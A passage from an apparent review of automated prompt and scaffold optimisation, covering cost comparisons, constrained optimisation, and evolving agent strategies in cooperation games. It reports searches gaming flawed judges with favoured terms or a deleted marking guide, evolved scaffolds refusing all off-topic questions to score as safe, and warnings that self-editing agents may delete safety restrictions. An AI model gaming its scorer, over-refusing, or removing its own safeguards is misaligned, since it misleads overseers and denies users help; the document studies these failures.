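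Answer format also explains much of the success of SPEAR, Lu and colleagues' optimiser, which analyses errors with code. On seven BIG-Bench Hard tasks with GPT-4o, SPEAR averaged 93.8% and GEPA 62.8%. But on three of the tasks, the starting prompt couldn't produce answers in the format the scorer required, and SPEAR fixed this on its first attempt. On the other four, its average lead over GEPA was only 3.3 points.

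A gain from better-formatted answers can still be useful if another program has to read them. But it may disappear under a different scorer, and it doesn't show that the model has become better at mathematics.

### Does evolution beat plain sampling at equal cost?

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, compared GEPA with plain sampling, which, like APE, has a model write many prompts and keeps the best, without reading records of failures or revising earlier attempts. These are the test scores with GPT-4.1 mini:

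| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Plain sampling | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 94.1 | 90.1 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

Plain sampling matched GEPA's average with 55% fewer rollouts and cost 32% less. Its prompts were also about a third to a sixth as long. With Qwen3 8B, plain sampling averaged 62.1 and GEPA averaged 62.5.

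The tie in the averages somewhat overstates how well plain sampling did. Plain sampling scored only 45.7 on HoVer with a small budget, so Chen reported a longer run with about as many rollouts as GEPA. With the small-budget score, plain sampling's average would fall to 59.6, although it would use only about a sixth of GEPA's rollouts. The scores come from single runs, and the budgets differ on most benchmarks.

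Budget alone doesn't seem to explain GEPA's lead on HotpotQA. When Chen gave plain sampling six times as many rollouts there, its score rose to 63.7 with GPT-4.1 mini, just behind GEPA, but didn't improve with Qwen3 8B. Reading the record of a run may help most when a task has several steps and the record shows which one failed. On LiveBench-Math, a longer search raised plain sampling's validation score but lowered its test score, as would be expected from selection noise.

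A simple method also did well in a test on chess puzzles. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried six optimisers on eight models in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. A random search over sets of worked examples had the same average gain as GEPA, though most of its gain came from one model. GEPA improved the average scores of more models (six of the eight). Each optimiser ran with its recommended settings, so the comparison didn't give them equal resources either.

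The strictest comparisons that account for compute come from searches that evolve programs instead of prompts. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, analysed 600 logged runs. Evolution used about six times as many tokens as independent sampling to produce the same number of programs. At equal token use, and excluding programs that exploited flaws in the scorer, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on one task, it was 23% to 28%. They also found, in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), that the ranking of search methods changes with the budget.

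Other work on programs disagrees about how good the simple methods are. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that at least one of two simple methods matched or beat purpose-built evolution in every setting it tested. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that such baselines did worse in three other settings, but it was promoting its own new method. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) provides clearer evidence for evolution. When GPT-5 proposed ideas for training a small language model, evolutionary search beat independent sampling from the second round onwards with the same number of ideas. However, the two methods may have used different numbers of tokens, which is the problem Oved and colleagues identified.

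For prompts, plain sampling is a strong competitor, and evolutionary search has not yet shown a general advantage over it at equal cost. The case for GEPA is strongest on tasks like HotpotQA, where its feedback contains useful information about individual steps.

### Does a good hand-written prompt remove the gain?

Giummarra and colleagues use the term headroom for the most that a better prompt could add:

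H = s_max − s_base

Here s_base is the score with the starting prompt and s_max is the best score that any prompt could achieve with the same model, task and scorer. Nobody can measure s_max, because the search may always have missed a better prompt. Finding a prompt that gains five points shows only that H was at least five. A better starting prompt raises s_base without changing s_max, so there is less to gain.

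On MATH-500, the hand-written prompt beat the one-line prompt by 2.0 points with DeepSeek and 4.0 with Qwen, and GEPA's prompt scored a further 3.6 points higher with both models. GEPA's gain with DeepSeek came from answer format and completion, so a person who had studied the failures might have written the same rules.

On HotpotQA, the hand-written prompt did worse than the one-line prompt with both models. In a pilot that started from a hand-tuned prompt, GEPA searched for almost ten hours and returned the starting prompt, while SkillOpt rejected all 20 of its proposed edits. The optimisers didn't improve on the one-line prompt either, so the pilot doesn't prove that hand-tuning had left no room for improvement.

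Hu and Tang give better evidence that starting from a good prompt reduces the gain, although their good prompts came from earlier searches rather than from people. When their loop started from a one-sentence prompt, it raised Qwen3.5-4B's held-out accuracy on TREC by 37 to 39 points, and nearly all of that gain came from the first rewrite. When it started from a competent prompt, held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 points with 256 validation questions but fell by 2.2 points with 16, even though the loop reported a 12.5-point improvement in the latter case.

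Optimisation can sometimes improve even a competent prompt substantially. SkillOpt's developers found a substantial gain over skill files written by people, and Lu and colleagues considerably improved a Banking77 prompt that already listed all 77 categories. Both groups were testing their own methods. Tests of an optimiser should still include a carefully written human prompt for comparison, because it is easy to get a large gain over one vague sentence.

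### Do reasoning models leave less to gain?

A stronger model usually starts with a higher score (s_base), which leaves almost no room for improvement on easy benchmarks. Lu and colleagues tested three optimisers on GSM8K with GPT-4o and got scores between 95.6% and 96.5%, and none of the optimisers made a real difference. GEPA also gained nothing on GSM8K in Hu and Tang's experiment, where Qwen3.5-4B already scored 95%.

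Results on harder tasks are mixed. In the chess experiment, Lesort and colleagues started all eight models with the prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move," and four improved significantly. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most, from 26.3% to 33.9%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8 27B and a small model called Jev 1.13 each gained about two percentage points.

GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2, which write long outputs before choosing a move, had no significant gain. Luna averaged about 1,500 tokens per move and Muse Spark about 8,200, compared with about 15 for most of the other models. These two results fit the idea that a model needs less instruction if it already works through a problem, but GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also failed to improve, and they answered in about 12 tokens.

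Luna and Muse Spark had room to improve, as each solved about 32% of the puzzles. A high error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a better prompt will help. Added text can also lower scores. When one optimiser added worked examples to the prompt, Luna's score fell from 31.7% to 23.2%.

The MATH-500 results show that prompt optimisation can still help a reasoning model, even when part of the gain is only in the final answer. The gain depends on what the model already does with a simple prompt, which varies by task and model.

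### Do optimised prompts transfer between models?

Lesort and colleagues also tested each model's best prompt on the other models. Scores rose in 31 of the 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two, though many of the changes were too small to be significant. The prompt from Jev improved all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, a larger gain than DeepSeek got from any prompt optimised for it. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered the scores of five of the other seven.

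Other studies disagree about how often a prompt survives the move:

| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) | 11 models, judging whether one text follows from another | Mostly no effect or a loss; accuracy changed by −1.4% on average |
| *APO-DD* (2026) | Prompts for separating mixed conversations, moved from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma-4-12B | Some fell below the starting prompt |
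| *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) | Prompts from DeepSeek-V3, moved to Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 | Usually a gain, but smaller than on DeepSeek-V3 |
| *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) | Prompts for questions about images, moved to Qwen3.5-4B from three other models | 1.2 to 2.8 points better than prompts that a rival method, TextGrad, had optimised on Qwen3.5-4B |

The last two papers had the more favourable results, and both tested their own optimisers. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, the prompt that the new method optimised directly on Qwen3.5-4B still did best.

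Moving a prompt from a large model to a small one may be especially risky, because the small model may be unable to follow long or complex instructions. In *PMPO* (2025), a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 77.2% on a navigation task with its own prompt and 58.4% with one from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better with the same Qwen prompt (86.0%) than with its own (80.0%).

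A prompt may also fail to transfer to a broader version of the same task. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play short games against the chess engine Stockfish, using the prompts that had helped them solve puzzles. The average quality of their moves didn't improve significantly.

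## How far can an optimised prompt steer behaviour?

When a search optimises a prompt for accuracy, an answer key defines success. People also use prompts to make a model admit when it doesn't know something, refuse harmful requests or call in human staff less often. To optimise a prompt for behaviour like this, someone has to decide what to measure, how much of the behaviour is enough and how much accuracy to give up for it.

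### APE's search for truthful answers

In 2022 Zhou and colleagues used APE to change how a model answers TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods about health, law, politics and other subjects. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 wrote 200 candidate instructions. The researchers used 100 of the questions to search for the best instructions and the other 717 to test them. Two other models, fine-tuned to judge answers, rated whether each one was true and whether it was informative. TruthfulQA's developers had found that such automatic judgements matched human ones more than 90% of the time.

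Zhou and colleagues picked the ten best instructions by each of three measures: the share of answers that were true, the share that were informative and the share that were both. APE's instructions produced answers that were both true and informative over 40% of the time, compared with 30% for a hand-written prompt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had chosen the hand-written prompt very carefully, so beating it is not surprising.

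The instructions tended to fall at either end of the trade-off between being truthful and being informative. Some made the model very truthful by letting it reply "No comment", which is never false but tells the reader almost nothing. If prompts are scored only on truthfulness, one that makes the model decline every question can get a perfect score.

Adding the two percentages doesn't solve this. Suppose all of prompt A's answers are true but only 10% are informative, while 55% of prompt B's answers are true, 55% are informative and 45% are both. Both prompts total 110, but B gives answers that are both true and informative four and a half times as often. B would therefore score higher on Zhou and colleagues' third measure, which counts only those answers.

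### Three ways to include a requirement

Suppose a search has found four prompts for a customer-service agent, with these invented results:

| Prompt | Tasks completed | Conversations that break a company rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 12% |
| B | 66% | 5% |
| C | 60% | 1% |
| D | 55% | 8% |

A weighted sum turns the two columns into one score, such as

score = tasks completed − w × rule-breaking

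The weight w is the number of points of completed tasks that one point of rule-breaking cancels out. A scores highest if w is below about 1.8, and C scores highest if w is above that. B never scores highest, because it beats A only if w is above 2 and beats C only if w is below 1.5.

With a hard constraint, the search maximises completed tasks while keeping rule-breaking within a set limit. If the limit is 5%, only B and C qualify, and B wins because it completes more tasks. C breaks the rules much less often than B, but going below the limit doesn't improve its score.

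A Pareto front keeps A, B and C but drops D, because B does better than D on both counts. People can then see the trade-offs before they choose a prompt, though the front may not contain any that they would accept.

### CAPO sets limits and adjusts the weights

Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, used hard constraints to optimise the system prompts of agents. If R(p) is the task score with prompt p, Cᵢ(p) is the measured cost for requirement i and τᵢ is the limit on that cost, the problem is to

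maximise R(p) subject to Cᵢ(p) ≤ τᵢ for every i

CAPO (Constraint-Aware Prompt Optimization) keeps a pool of prompts and ranks them by

J(p, λ) = R(p) − Σ λᵢ (Cᵢ(p) − τᵢ)

where each λᵢ is a weight that changes during the search. After each round, the program looks at the average cost C̄ᵢ of the best prompts and updates the weight:

λᵢ ← λᵢ + β (C̄ᵢ − τᵢ)

It also keeps the weight λᵢ between zero and a fixed maximum. Suppose β is 10 and the limit on rule-breaking is 5% of conversations. If the best prompts lead to rule-breaking in 12% of conversations, the weight rises by 10 × (0.12 − 0.05) = 0.7. If that rate then falls to 3%, the weight drops by 0.2. The language model that rewrites the prompts also receives the weights and a summary of failures, so it can focus on the requirement that the prompts are furthest from meeting.

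At any moment, CAPO still ranks prompts by a weighted sum, so it could overlook a prompt like B in the example. The theory behind the method rules this out only by assuming that prompts are points in a smooth space. Dong and colleagues' program also checks whether prompts meet the limits, which may help in practice.

They tested CAPO on TAU2-Bench, where an agent has to help simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The limits covered requests for a human agent, tool calls beyond those in a reference solution, and the length of the system prompt. These are the percentages of tasks completed, with a tick where the prompt met every limit:

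| Domain and model | Starting prompt | GEPA | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5-mini | 25.0 ✓ | 30.0 ✓ | 45.0 ✓ |
| Airline, GPT-5.1 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 45.0 ✓ |
| Retail, GPT-5-mini | 50.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 ✓ |
| Retail, GPT-5.1 | 62.5 | 45.0 | 62.5 ✓ |
| Telecom, GPT-5-mini | 40.0 | 32.5 | 50.0 ✓ |
| Telecom, GPT-5.1 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 75.0 ✓ |

CAPO met every limit in all six settings. GEPA, which used a fixed score with equal weights, did so in one, and a method that ranked prompts by Pareto front did so in none. Dong and colleagues report that the best acceptable CAPO prompt never completed fewer tasks than the starting prompt, but in their results for the airline with GPT-5.1, task completion fell from 55% to 45%. The starting prompt there broke two of the limits, so meeting them may have reduced task completion.

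The ticks exaggerate some of the differences because they don't distinguish near misses from large ones. With GPT-5.1, the starting prompt for the shop missed one limit by half a percentage point, and in one telecom test the Pareto method missed the prompt-length limit by about 20 characters. Scores change in steps of 5 points for the airline and 2.5 points for the shop and telecom, which suggests test sets of about 20 and 40 tasks. On 20 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points.

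CAPO also made a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests. The chatbot refused 17.2% of them with the starting prompt, above the limit of 12%, and 7.8% with the optimised prompt. Its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 93.0% to 89.8%. With a second version of CAPO, which lets any prompt in the pool become a parent, accuracy fell less, to 92.2%, but failures on harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 3.1%, still within the 5% limit.

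The reliability of a limit depends on the measurements behind it. When Dong and colleagues added random noise to the measured costs, the airline and telecom prompts broke at least one limit. They also say that CAPO is no substitute for hard safeguards where an agent's actions are irreversible or the stakes are high.

### MOAE keeps a range of trade-offs

Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a Pareto front in *MOAE* (Multi-Objective Agent Evolution). Their method runs a new search for each request and changes a short set of rules for planning, using tools, checking results and stopping. It scores each rollout on how well the agent did the task, how sound its steps were, and how much untrusted text from its tools influenced its actions.

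The first rollout uses the default rules. MOAE then runs two generations. In each, it makes one new set of rules for each of the three objectives, normally starting from the candidate that does best on that objective. This gives 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 rollouts. MOAE keeps every candidate that no other candidate dominates. After the search, it discards candidates that do worse than the first rollout on the task or on safety, and chooses among the rest by a fixed order of priorities.

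Jiang and colleagues tested it on 180 travel-planning requests. Higher task scores and lower risk scores are better:

| Method | Qwen3-30B task | Qwen3-30B risk | Gemma-4-31B task | Gemma-4-31B risk | DeepSeek-V4-Pro task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rules, one rollout | 0.493 | 0.533 | 0.748 | 0.304 | 0.631 | 0.275 |
| Default rules, best of seven | 0.557 | 0.369 | 0.816 | 0.280 | 0.705 | 0.244 |
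| Weighted sum | 0.546 | 0.391 | 0.792 | 0.207 | 0.643 | 0.280 |
| MOAE, balanced choice | 0.585 | 0.400 | 0.844 | 0.208 | 0.726 | 0.179 |
| MOAE, safest candidate | 0.497 | 0.129 | 0.650 | 0.063 | 0.538 | 0.022 |

MOAE's balanced choice beat the weighted sum on the task with all three models, but the weighted sum did about as well on safety with Qwen and Gemma. The weighted sum was also not a strong baseline, since it used equal weights and scored lower on the task than running the default rules seven times and picking the best result.

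The last row shows the advantage of keeping the whole front. With Gemma, a user who cares most about safety can cut the risk score from 0.208 to 0.063 without a new search, by accepting a fall in the task score from 0.844 to 0.650. With a weighted sum, a change of priorities would generally mean running the search again.

MOAE found a candidate that beat the first rollout on all three objectives in only 13.9% of requests. In the travel-planning test, the same evaluator guided the search, chose the winner and provided the final scores, so any mistakes it made probably inflated the results. In AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the text that tools return, MOAE reduced successful attacks on Qwen3 from six of 64 cases (9.4%) to none.

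### AgentBreeder evolves safer scaffolds

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) applies the same idea to whole scaffolds, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mutate and combine their code. It groups similar scaffolds and takes parents from the Pareto front of each group, so that one successful design doesn't take over the population.

In its defensive mode, the search scores scaffolds on both capability and safety. For safety, each scaffold answers prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, and a language model judges the replies using questions based on the principles that Anthropic published for Claude. Rosser and Foerster started from seven hand-designed scaffolds and ran 20 generations of ten new ones, separately for each of three capability benchmarks. They report test results on 250 held-out questions per benchmark:

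| Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven starting scaffolds, DROP (reading) | 61.4–78.0 | 18.0–40.8 | 85.2–87.2 |
| Chosen scaffold, DROP | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Seven starting scaffolds, MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.6–81.6 | 18.0–40.8 | 85.2–87.2 |
| Chosen scaffold, MMLU | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Seven starting scaffolds, GPQA (graduate science) | 28.4–32.4 | 18.0–40.8 | 85.2–87.2 |
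| Chosen scaffold, GPQA | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4% over the safest starting scaffold. Two of the three searches roughly doubled the safety score, with gains of about 111% and 107%, but the third raised it by only about 21%. They also say that capability stayed the same or rose, but the chosen DROP scaffold scored lower on reading than six of the seven starting scaffolds.

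The results depended on what the search rewarded. When Rosser and Foerster scored only capability, safety changed little. When they reversed the safety score to reward harmful replies, the worst evolved scaffold gave such replies 81.6% of the time, up from 76.8% for the worst starting scaffold. They conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones. However, that increase was within the margin of error, and the starting scaffolds left much less room for harm to increase than for safety to improve.

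### How a search exploits a flawed judge

Another scaffold from the same search scored higher on safety than the chosen GPQA scaffold, at 95.2, but its helpfulness was only 49.6. Some of the evolved scaffolds gave a standard apology and refused any question outside their own subject, and the judge marked these refusals as safe. This is the same trick as "No comment" in APE's experiment. Rosser and Foerster caught it because they also measured helpfulness, which was not part of the search, and they excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best.

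Any flaw in a scorer can mislead a search. In the rhyming task, for example, APE's winning instruction was to repeat the input word. A language-model judge is especially vulnerable because its scores depend on tone, vocabulary and layout as well as content. Generating many variants and keeping those the judge scores highly is enough to exploit this weakness.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case involving an agent that reviews contracts. A language model acted as the judge, comparing the agent's explanation of each fault with one written by a human reviewer. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a set passage full of terms that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding faults did not change.

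Another of Wahi's searches was meant to improve the judge, which rated software from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the whole marking guide with a placeholder. The judge then gave answers that the program couldn't read, and the program silently recorded each one as a 3. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scores were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search selected the placeholder.

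Wahi's evidence is a field report by one person, based on single runs and mostly on very small sets of cases. The suites that scored explanations had fewer than 20 cases each. No one total below 20 can give both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two figures must cover different numbers of cases or combine several suites. Even so, both examples clearly show how a score can improve without the work improving.

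Held-out questions expose selection noise, but they give little protection against gains that come from using words the judge scores highly, because the judge will score those words highly on new questions too. Detecting these false gains requires a different measure, such as Rosser and Foerster's helpfulness score, or a person who reads the answers.

Wahi's remedy is to let fixed rules overrule the judge. His program rejects a new prompt if, for example, it changes the required output format or tells the agent to use forbidden tools. It also drops prompts that lower the measured pass rate. These checks blocked or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds of optimisation. Wahi did not run the same searches without the checks, so we can't tell how much they improved the final prompts.

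### What can people learn from the winning prompt?

Optimised prompts are written in ordinary language, so people can read them, but some are more informative than others. GEPA's long prompts often explain a task well. Its rules for writing a second search query, or for removing private details in the PUPA example, could be used unchanged in a manual for human staff. Promptbreeder's best prompt for GSM8K is the single word "SOLUTION", which contains nothing about arithmetic.

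"SOLUTION" may have worked because the model had no training in following instructions and only continued text, and in textbooks a worked answer often follows that heading. But this explanation comes from knowledge of the model, not from the prompt. "The correlation is present", the best prompt OPRO found for two LLaMa models on the same kind of problem, is harder to explain. Zhou and colleagues noted in 2022 that models don't seem to understand prompts the way people do.

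A clear prompt can also mislead readers about why it works. In Giummarra and colleagues' experiment, GEPA's prompt instructed DeepSeek to output only a boxed answer. Much of the benefit came from letting the model finish before it ran out of space, although the instruction looks like a rule about format.

Sensible changes to wording can also have no benefit. Wahi tried to bring a judge of code quality closer to reference ratings by rewriting its marking guide in four successive rounds, adding stricter definitions and rules for known faults. Exact agreement fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. In the next round he left the guide unchanged but had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, and agreement rose to 51.9%. The judge matched the reference ratings on only five more of the 54 software directories than in the previous round, and a model had produced most of those ratings, so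 the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a reader comparing the versions would probably have expected the four rewrites to help more.

Finding out which rules in a long prompt matter means removing them one at a time and rerunning the tests, which can take more rollouts than the search. Suppose a prompt has 20 rules, and the score difference from removing one has a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, close to what Giummarra and colleagues measured on HotpotQA. A standard error of one percentage point then requires (0.2/0.01)² = 400 tasks per rule, or 8,000 rollouts for all 20, which is more than GEPA took to find its best HotpotQA prompts for Qwen3 8B. SkillOpt's record of accepted edits provides some of this information without new tests, because the program tested each batch of changes before keeping it.

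Reading an optimised prompt works best for catching crude cheating. Anyone who read the prompts would have noticed the instruction to repeat the input word, the passage of favourite terms and the missing marking guide. Wahi reports that only a human check caught the missing guide.

### Prompts and weights as means of control

Instead of changing a prompt, a developer can train the behaviour into the model's weights. This requires access to the weights and suitable training data, and many developers have neither. A prompt works with any model that accepts text. A developer can also compare two versions of a prompt line by line and restore the old one in seconds if the new one causes trouble.

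Dong and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between training an agent's weights and optimising its prompts. For the first method, they trained two Qwen3 agents with GRPO, subtracting fixed penalties for too many tool calls and requests for human help. For the second, they used DCAPO, a version of CAPO that trains a separate model to rewrite prompts and leaves the agent unchanged. These are the percentages of tasks completed, again with a tick where the agent met every limit. The DCAPO results are for the version that rewrites each prompt twice.

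| Agent and domain | Starting prompt | Weights trained, light penalties | Weights trained, heavy penalties | DCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 0.0 ✓ | 30.0 ✓ | 15.0 | 30.0 ✓ |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 25.0 | 25.0 | 2.5 ✓ | 30.0 ✓ |
| Qwen3-8B, telecom | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 ✓ |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 15.0 | 15.0 ✓ | 0.0 ✓ | 25.0 ✓ |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 45.0 | 30.0 ✓ | 12.5 ✓ | 37.5 ✓ |
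| Qwen3-32B, telecom | 25.0 | 17.5 ✓ | 2.5 ✓ | 30.0 ✓ |

When trained with heavy penalties, the larger agent kept within its limits but stopped completing most tasks. DCAPO also kept within the limits and did more of the work. However, DCAPO adjusted its weight for each limit during the search, while the training used fixed penalties. The result may show that adjustable penalties work better than fixed ones, rather than that prompts control behaviour better than training. The agents were also weak at these tasks, and the test sets were again small.

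Models often fail to follow even an optimised prompt. In another of Dong and colleagues' tests, an assistant had to protect private information and obey exact instructions. CAPO reduced the assistant's instruction-following errors from 62.0% to 55.6%, which met the 60% limit, but the assistant still failed more than half the time. A rule's position can matter as well as its content. Wahi found that an instruction not to call tools had no effect at the end of a prompt, because an earlier line told the agent to call them. The instruction worked only at the top of the relevant part of the prompt, with a statement that it took priority.

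Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that a search can game its score whether it trains weights, selects among outputs or revises prompts, and that the location of the scorer's flaw affects what each method ends up favouring. Gaming through a prompt differs in that it may leave a trace people can read.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which describes an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, makes a similar case for keeping the weights fixed. It argues that people can watch every part of such a system, which gives strong protection, but that watching is no longer enough by itself if the weights also change. The paper also suggests requiring each new version to pass safety tests before it can produce the next. It supports these views with reasoning and doesn't measure how often human overseers would catch a harmful change.

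*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent allowed to edit its own scaffold may delete the safety restrictions written there. The agent's developers put their safeguards where it couldn't change them. These included isolated test environments, limited network access and a check that rejected edits to anything outside the scaffold.

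## How are strategies generated and mutated in populations of agents?

A strategy for dealing with other agents may be a single sentence that one generation passes to the next, such as a rule for how much to give a stranger. Its score depends on the strategies the other agents use, so its fitness can change even when its wording doesn't. When a search optimises a prompt for arithmetic, by contrast, the questions stay the same whichever prompts survive.

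### When fitness depends on the other agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o write aggressive and cooperative strategies for playing 1,000 rounds against the same opponent. These are the average points per round for the strategy in each row:

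| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

Suppose a share a of a large population is aggressive and players meet at random. The average payoffs are then

aggressive: 1.81a + 2.09(1 − a)

cooperative: 1.55a + 3.00(1 − a)

and they are equal when a is about 0.78. If half the population is aggressive, cooperative players earn 2.28 and aggressive players 1.95, so cooperation spreads. If 90% is aggressive, cooperative players earn only 1.70 and aggressive players 1.84, so aggression spreads.

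Selection can therefore leave every player worse off. Each player in an aggressive population earns 1.81, compared with 3.00 in a cooperative one, but a single cooperative newcomer among aggressive players would earn even less and probably disappear. A search for accurate prompts doesn't have this problem, because keeping the more accurate ones doesn't make the questions harder.

### The donor game

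Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, study 12 agents that all use the same model. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource and plays 12 rounds. In each round, the program pairs the agents as donor and recipient. The donor decides how much to give up, and the recipient receives twice that amount. Donors become recipients in the next round.

The agents would finish with 30,720 units on average if every donor gave everything, and with 10 if nobody gave anything. But a gift brings the donor no direct return. The pairings are also meant to stop two agents from meeting again, although 12 rounds with 11 possible partners must produce some repeats. Generosity can therefore benefit the donor only if agents give more to those who have been generous to others. To make this possible, each donor sees how much the recipient gave in the previous round,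 how much that recipient's partner gave in the round before that, and so on, for up to three steps.

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy before the game. Afterwards, the six agents with the most resources survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to "Modify this advice to create your own strategy." Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times for each model.

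With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agents' average resources rose over the generations. With Gemini 1.5 Flash they did not rise reliably, and several runs improved and then collapsed. With GPT-4o they fell in all five runs, though by very little in absolute terms. Example strategies from Claude and GPT-4o show the same trends. A randomly chosen Claude agent from the first generation began by donating 40%, and one from the tenth began by donating 62%. With GPT-4o, the opening donation fell from 20% to 6%.

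The strategies also became more complicated. The tenth-generation Claude strategy weights each step of the recipient's record differently and raises donations in the last 14% of rounds. The last rule never takes effect, because the agents don't know how long the game is. Selection acts on the whole strategy, so a useless rule can survive if it appears with useful ones.

Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of five runs. Average first-generation donations in those runs were 50%, 53% and 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation can't get started below some threshold, much like the tipping point in the payoff table, but five runs are too few to establish one. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024), a language model rephrased ten-word descriptions of agents' personalities, and selection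 favoured those with high scores. There too, the outcome after 40 generations depended on the initial descriptions, and even similar starting sets led to different strategies.

In another version of the donor game, donors could spend some of their resources to take away twice as much from the recipient. Claude agents ended up richer with this option, although they used it in only about one encounter in 1,700. Having the option available may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance, since the runs varied so much. Gemini agents used the option in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

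### Why the donor game needs a neutral control

The model that writes a new agent's strategy is given the rules of the game and may favour generous or cautious strategies regardless of how the survivors played. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors and new GPT-4o agents less so, which alone could make generosity rise over generations of Claude agents and fall over generations of GPT-4o agents.

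Let m be the average share that a whole generation donates, s the average for its six survivors and n the average for the six new agents. If the survivors go on donating the same share, the average changes by

(s + n)/2 − m = (s − m) + (n − s)/2

The first term on the right is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of mutation. Suppose a generation donates 50% on average, its survivors also donate 50%, and the new agents donate 54%. The average rises by two points, entirely because of mutation.

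There is some evidence that selection favoured more generous agents. It did so in six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes describe the effect as quite weak, and six generations out of about ten is close to the half expected by chance.

Measuring the two effects is difficult because surviving agents don't keep donating the same share. Many strategies tell an agent to give more to generous partners, so a survivor can donate more because the newcomers are generous, even though the text of its strategy hasn't changed. Vallinder and Hughes therefore propose testing new strategies against a fixed set of other agents.

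A neutral control would test the effect of mutation over a whole run by choosing the six survivors at random and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. If donations still rose as quickly, selection would not be needed to explain the rise. The scores would also have to be hidden or shuffled, because a model given the scores can copy the most successful strategy, which would reintroduce some selection.

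Such drift can be large. In the market experiment reported in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), average accuracy rose from 38% to 67% under a neutral control. The change was not statistically significant, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for adaptation.

### Selection among strategies for the prisoner's dilemma

Willis and colleagues' experiment had no mutation during evolution, so biased mutation can't explain its results. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three styles of prompt. GPT-4o then turned every strategy into a Python program. Each of the 12 players in a population inherited one of the three attitudes and played a random strategy of that kind in each match.

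After everyone has played everyone else, the program copies one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and replaces a randomly chosen player with the copy. It repeats this until only one attitude is left. Biologists call this a Moran process. In the neutral case, without selection, an attitude's chance of taking over equals its share of the starting population.

These are the percentages of 100 runs that ended with only aggressive players, for two of the prompt styles. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite.

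| Model and prompt | 33% aggressive at start | 67% aggressive at start | 33% at start, noise | 67% at start, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 14 | 66 | 16 | 59 |
| GPT-4o, with self-criticism | 19 | 49 | 28 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic | 4 | 36 | 15 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with self-criticism | 16 | 50 | 37 | 60 |

Aggression usually took over less often than its starting share would predict by chance. The one figure above that share, 37%, is within the margin of error. GPT-4o's 66% almost exactly matches chance because all three attitudes earn about 1.94 points per round in a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players, so luck decides which one spreads first.

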